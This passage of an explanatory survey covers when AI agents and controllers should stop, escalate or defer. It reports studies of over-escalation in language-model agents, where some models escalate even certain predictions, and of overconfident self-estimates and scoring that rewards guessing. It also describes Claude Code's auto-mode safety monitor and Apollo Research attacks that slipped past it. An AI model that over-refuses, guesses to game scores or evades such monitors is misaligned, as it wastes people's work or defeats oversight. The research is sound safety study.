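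SeqRejectron's soundness requirement leaves out this cost because it counts only costs before the stop. A car could follow the expert's route perfectly, stop in the middle of a junction and still meet the requirement. *Learning When to Stop* therefore analyses a second measure, which lets the expert take over and compares the total cost to the end of the task with what the expert would have incurred alone. A system does badly on this measure if it hands over in a position from which the expert cannot recover. In the deterministic case, a system that stops before it first departs from the expert hands over in a situation the expert would have reached anyway.

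This still requires an expert who can take over immediately. The mentor problem similarly assumes that the agent receives advice before the situation changes. A car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres in the five seconds that a distracted passenger might take to look up and grab the wheel. If the answer will be slow, the system has to ask while a safe action is still available.

Some methods hand control to a backup policy instead of a person. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a learned function that estimates how far a system is from a state in which failure is unavoidable. A filter switches from the ordinary policy to a learned backup when this estimate, minus a margin for error, is too low. The margin grows after the function overestimates safety, by the same rule Gibbs and Candès used for stock volatility.

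In two simulated driving tasks, the filter caused fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues describe the backup policy as the safest available according to the learned function, but they do not certify that it is safe, and the learned function is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar states. Their guarantee limits only the long-run share of errors, as measured by that function, so the first error could still be a crash.

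Other methods count inaction as safe by definition. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the probability that a treatment leaves someone worse off than no treatment would have. A policy that treats nobody has a harm rate of zero, even if some of the untreated people die of a curable disease. Jin and Egami therefore look for the policy that brings the most benefit within the limit. The definition suits an optional treatment for a healthy person, but not treatment for sepsis, where doing nothing is one of the most dangerous choices.

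A designer can make stopping safer by planning for it before the system starts. A delivery robot could choose routes with frequent places to wait, and a surgical robot could pause for approval before each cut instead of halfway through one. This may slow the task, and it works only while the places to stop remain safe. For example, a blizzard could force a self-driving car to stop and also bury the hard shoulder where it planned to do so.

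## Language-model agents that must act or escalate

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending a message or approving an application. At each step the agent can go ahead or escalate, which means leaving the decision to a person. Unless the designer adds a separate rule, the model's default behavior determines how often the agent escalates. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this behavior in eight models and then tried to change it.

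### One prediction, then one decision

The four main tasks come from records of human decisions. The model predicts whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each test has two turns.

1. The model reads a description of the case and a hint drawn from past cases. For a loan, the hint might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model gives its prediction and a one-sentence reason.
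2. The model sees its own prediction and either implements it or escalates.

The hint gives how often a prediction based on it will be right, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot each model's escalation rate against a known accuracy. They ran 250 cases under each condition.

By Chow's rule, an agent should escalate when the probability that its intended action is right is below 1 − 1/R, where R is the loss from a wrong action divided by the loss from escalating. If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, the agent should escalate when that probability is below 75%.

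### Implicit thresholds

All eight models escalated less often when the hint was more accurate, but at the same accuracy their escalation rates differed widely. To compare the models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each one's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the implicit threshold. For example, a model that escalates 80% of cases when the hint is 60% accurate and 40% when it is 90% accurate has an implicit threshold of 82.5%.

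The last column of the table converts each threshold into the cost ratio R for which it would be the best choice.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

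A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even for predictions that are certain to be right, which no cost ratio justifies. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself, but a company that deploys one of these models in effect accepts a cost ratio it never chose. If it replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its agent would start acting on many predictions it used to escalate.

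Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger OpenAI model is less cautious than its smaller counterpart. The thresholds of newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have to be measured, not guessed from these results. The figures are also rough, because a straight line hides how irregularly several models' escalation rates rose and fell with accuracy.

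### Overconfidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and measured how often each model escalated. They found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate, and treated it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. If the model in the example escalates 60% of cases without a hint, its self-estimate is 75%. If its predictions are actually right 65% of the time, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

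An overconfident agent applies too low a threshold. With R at 4, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points escalates only when its true accuracy is below 65%. On a case where it is 70% accurate, the expected loss from acting is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times the loss from escalating, so it should escalate.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loan conditions and up to 27 points too high on comments.

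Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, but still escalated most cases, so a developer has to measure both the self-estimate and the threshold. The self-estimates are less certain than the thresholds because the method assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty in the same way as to a number in the prompt.

### Stating the costs

The next tests measured how often models made the better choice when an error was treated as four times as bad as an escalation. The researchers added a sentence stating this ratio, let the model reason more before answering, or did both.

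| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The prompts for the first and third rows did not mention the costs, so those rows show only how close each model's default behavior came to a 75% threshold. The other two rows are a fairer test. Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs made almost no difference unless it could also reason about them. Even when GPT-5-mini was told the costs and could reason about them, it made the higher-cost choice in about one case in eight. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so their figures are less precise.

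### Training the model to do the arithmetic

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B further on example answers that follow a fixed procedure. The model reads the accuracy in the hint, subtracts it from 100%, multiplies the result by the cost ratio and escalates if the product exceeds 1. With a 91% accurate hint, the product is 1.8 at a cost ratio of 20, so the model escalates, and 0.9 at a cost ratio of 10, so it acts.

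The trained model made the lower-cost choice in at least 98% of cases, and usually in 100%, on every task and for every wording of the costs. Without the hint, correct decisions fell from 100% to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, which was usually between 75% and 85% and generally too high.

The 84% understates the damage because it averages over six cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 2, acting is right whenever the accuracy is above 50%, and at a ratio of 50, escalating is right unless the accuracy is above 98%. An invented figure of 80% gives the right decision in nearly all such cases. At a ratio of 4, where it matters whether the accuracy is 70% or 80%, the share of correct decisions fell to between 48% and 68%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

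The accuracy in the hint is a success rate on past cases of the same kind, so no such rate exists for an unforeseen case. A program could supply the rate for the nearest familiar kind, but that rate would not apply, even if the model calculated correctly with it. Training taught the model to use an estimate of its accuracy, but in an unfamiliar case the hard part is getting that estimate.

### Confidence when evidence is missing

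An agent without a supplied figure needs its own confidence to fall when it has less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. It first saw up to 18 still frames from each video, and then only 6.

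| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with every valid answer accepted | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Mean confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Answer rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it has too little evidence, because its confidence fell by only 3% when two thirds of the frames were removed. The table supports a milder conclusion. Accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, probably because six frames are often enough to answer the question, so a small drop in confidence was roughly appropriate. The threshold also worked, because the system answered fewer questions at the same error rate. In Ortiz's example, the model answered a question about two dogs correctly with 18 frames and incorrectly with 6, at a confidence of 0.70. A threshold of 0.71 would have withheld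 the wrong answer.

Two other results from the study are more worrying. When frames were removed, the model still answered 81% of questions about what is visible in a scene, but wrong answers rose from about 6 to 11 among the 81 questions answered. Ortiz also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With 300 questions, both differences could be partly due to chance.

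### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models may answer when they should abstain partly because of how developers score them. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, point out that tests which count only correct answers give systems an incentive to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses on 200 questions, with a 25% chance of being right on each, will on average gain 50 points and give 150 wrong answers, which carry no penalty. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will therefore keep the one that guesses.

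Taking points away for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3 × (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. With this penalty, the same 200 guesses would lose 400 points. The penalty has to reflect the harm errors do in actual use, so one test cannot suit every use.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on checking scientific claims and answering biomedical questions from published evidence. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, but withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially when a moderate share of questions was still answered. Their system splits each question into conditions and checks each one against the evidence. It takes its confidence from the essential condition that the evidence settles most clearly, so missing evidence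 on another condition does not lower it. For example, the system can answer a biomedical question "yes" with high confidence when one condition has strong support and another has no evidence either way.

### When several models agree on a wrong answer

Another possible warning sign is disagreement between models. In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. A simple rule is to act once they all agree. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this rule fails and uses conformal prediction to decide when to escalate.

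Three models debated ten-option multiple-choice questions in eight professional subjects over four rounds, and each model gave a probability for every option. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 469 (24%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues average the three sets of probabilities and use 1 minus the average as the nonconformity score. They calibrate on half of the questions in each subject and aim for 95% coverage. Like the kitchen robot, the system acts only if the prediction set contains exactly one answer. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, or reviews the whole question if the set is empty. The table shows the number of questions on which the models agreed after the last round, and the share of those questions that had several answers in the set.

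| Subject | Agreed on a wrong answer | Of these, escalated | Agreed on the right answer | Of these, escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |

In total the method escalated about 480 wrong agreements and 1,095 right ones, so a person would receive more than two needless questions for each error caught. In law it escalated nearly everything, and the sets averaged 6.9 of the ten options. In mathematics it escalated only 4 of the 35 wrong agreements. The models already agreed on the right answer to 93% of questions, so sets with a single answer could almost meet the 95% target and few needed to be larger.

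A much simpler rule, escalating whenever the highest average probability was below 0.95, did about as well as the conformal method. It caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and needlessly escalated 26.8% of the right ones. It missed about 15 more errors than the conformal method but asked about 175 fewer needless questions. The conformal method is worth the extra work if a missed error is at least twelve times as bad as a needless question, or if the reviewer benefits from a list of candidate answers.

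The coverage guarantee holds only for a round fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues also tested stopping the debate as soon as one answer remains in the set. In each subject, 90% to 97% of the answers settled this way before the last round were correct, but the guarantee does not cover this rule because the stopping round depends on the question.

### Handing over partway through a task

An agent can also escalate partway through a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a small model that continually estimates how likely its answer is to be right and passes the task to a stronger model when the estimate falls too low. This is the same decision as deferring to a radiologist, although both parties are programs.

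The estimated chance of success starts at the small model's usual success rate and changes with each piece of text the model writes. Suppose the usual rate is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model hesitates in a way that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. The odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and the estimate falls to 43%.

On the last step, handing the task to a stronger model gives a lower expected loss when the agent's estimated chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the loss from handing over and L is the loss from an error. If q is 0.9 and γ is 15% of L, the threshold is 0.75. Earlier in the task, it is better to wait for more evidence unless the estimate is very low. In Shaikh's simulation with these values, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. A rule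 that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of tasks at the first step.

Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average after writing 29% of its answer. Together the two models solved 74.7% and produced about as much text as the small model did alone. When the small model finished every answer before deciding whether to hand over the task, the pair solved 75% but produced 41% more text. These text totals count both models' output equally, although the larger model costs more to run.

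Shaikh names confident errors as the method's main weakness. When 30% of the failing tasks in a simulation gave the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases the model handed over fell from 47% to 37%. In the programming test, the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong, so handing over those 43 would not have helped. The estimate was close to useless at the start of an answer and became informative only gradually, so a model that hands over early relies on weak evidence.

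### What users do with permission requests

Programming agents provide the best data on how people respond when an agent often asks for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, and it can still work that way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gives a figure of 93%, which appears to be earlier.

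Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits the pattern of alarm fatigue seen in hospitals, but fatigue cannot explain all the approvals, since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If people treat each request as a formality, asking less often would help only a little. The testers may also have been less careful than developers are with their own code, because they worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk.

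Users who receive too many permission requests also switch them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, usually broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off altogether.

The kind of question also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan can change the direction of the work, while refusing one command out of hundreds usually just interrupts it.

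Anthropic responded with auto mode, which it announced in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and made the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. A second model checks each risky action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. In the experiment, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

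These figures are Anthropic's own, published to support its decision to make auto mode the default. They show that an automatic check can beat inattentive people at spotting obvious dangers, but they provide little evidence of how it compares with careful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How new the test conditions were

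None of these studies tested an agent in a kind of situation its designers had not foreseen. Wang and colleagues split each set of exam questions at random, which makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable by design. Shaikh trained and tested the success estimate on different tasks from the same collection. Ortiz changed how much the model could see but used the same questions and videos.

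DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left the film task out of the training data. The trained model still made the lower-cost choice every time, but each film question came with a hint in the familiar format, so the arithmetic was unchanged. Removing the hint was the harder test, even though the bookings and loans were of a familiar kind.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, came closest. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and shared with Anthropic some of those that got past the automatic check. Anthropic improved the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but let through about 2% of those it had caught. The proportion that got through fell from 12% to 7% across both the shared and unseen attacks. The unseen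 attacks were new examples of dangers that both companies already had in mind, such as stealing data, so the 7% does not show how often the check would miss a danger that neither had considered.
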